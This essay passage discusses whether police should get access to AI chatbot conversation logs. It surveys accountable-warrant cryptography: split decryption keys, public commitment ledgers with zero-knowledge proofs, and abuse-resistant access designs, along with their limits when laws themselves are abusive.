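The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits add another argument for access, because the logs are evidence about OpenAI's conduct as well as the attacker's. The plaintiffs need them to show how ChatGPT responded to her. OpenAI wanted to keep the logs sealed, and the government of British Columbia wanted them released. If every provider deleted everything immediately, this would protect users from surveillance, but people harmed by a product might lose the evidence they need against its provider.

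Security researchers have mostly objected to the method governments propose. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen of them, including several inventors of modern cryptography, warned that a system built to give police access to encrypted data would be complex and attract attackers. Their warning looked more credible in 2024, when Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

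British intelligence officials have replied that access can be designed carefully and its general workings made public. In a 2018 essay, two of them argued that the details would probably become public anyway, and that criminals wouldn't switch services once they knew about the scheme.

### Can a secret search leave a public trace?

Cryptographers have proposed systems that let police search data with a warrant but make it hard to search without one. In *Secure Protocols for Accountable Warrant Execution* (2014), Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh split the power to decrypt among several independent authorities. An AI provider using this system would encrypt each conversation under a label such as the account and the date. A court could then authorise the release of one account's conversations from one week, and the authorities would jointly produce a key for only those conversations.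 An auditor could later check that investigators had opened only what the court had allowed.

This is much safer than giving the police a master key, as happened with Lavabit, or combining the shares of a split key. As with any split key, the authorities holding the shares have to be independent. Placing some of them abroad would help, although the Hushmail case shows that a foreign court may cooperate.

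Secrecy creates another difficulty. Police often need to keep a search secret so that the suspect doesn't destroy evidence, and courts can forbid companies to mention it. Many such orders stay sealed for years, so the public can't tell how often judges grant them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by Jonathan Frankle and four colleagues, shows how to make secret orders traceable:

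1. When a judge issues a secret order, the court's computer combines it with a long random number, hashes the result and posts the hash in a public ledger. This hash is called a commitment.
2. The police and the company post commitments to what they requested and disclosed. They add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show, for example, that the company disclosed no more accounts than the judge had authorised.
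3. Courts use secure multi-party computation to publish totals, such as the number of accounts searched, without revealing the figures for any individual judge.
4. When the need for secrecy ends, the court releases the order and the random number. Anyone can hash them and confirm that nobody has rewritten the order since.

The random number stops a suspect from hashing the likely wording of an order against her and finding a match in the ledger. The ledger also shows when a court has failed to unseal an order on time. But it can't reveal a search that nobody recorded, such as one in which an agent persuaded an engineer to copy the student's letter informally.

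Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer tried to close that gap in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021) by making decryption depend on the public record. In their first design, every encrypted message carries an extra sealed part, which the police can open only if a valid warrant for the sender was already active when she sent the message. Someone who stole the police's keys could not read messages in secret, because they would also have to get a warrant into the public record.

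That design covers only messages sent after the warrant. A second design would also let the police open older messages, but it needs a powerful kind of encryption that nobody knows how to build efficiently. The first design's limit could be an advantage for an AI provider, because police with a warrant could follow a suspect's future conversations but couldn't read anything the student had written before anyone suspected her.

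### When the law itself authorises the abuse

All three designs can check that a search follows the rules, but not that the rules are fair. For example, a government could make it a crime to "undermine confidence in public institutions", and a judge could sign a valid warrant for everyone who has used a chatbot to complain about university funding. Because the warrant is valid, the independent authorities would produce the keys. The zero-knowledge proofs would confirm that the police had opened only the accounts on the list.

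The public totals might still help. If the number of accounts searched jumped from 200 one year to 40,000 the next, journalists would ask why, and voters or a higher court might stop the searches. That depends on a free press and independent courts, which a government intent on punishing critics may already have weakened. Such a government could also pass a law abolishing the ledger or replacing the authorities.

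Key holders in other countries could refuse to help, and a company could refuse to build the search. The government could then block the service. The student would lose the chatbot, but the police would not get her old letter if the only usable keys were abroad. If the provider had deleted the letter and kept no label describing it, it would have nothing to give the police under any government.
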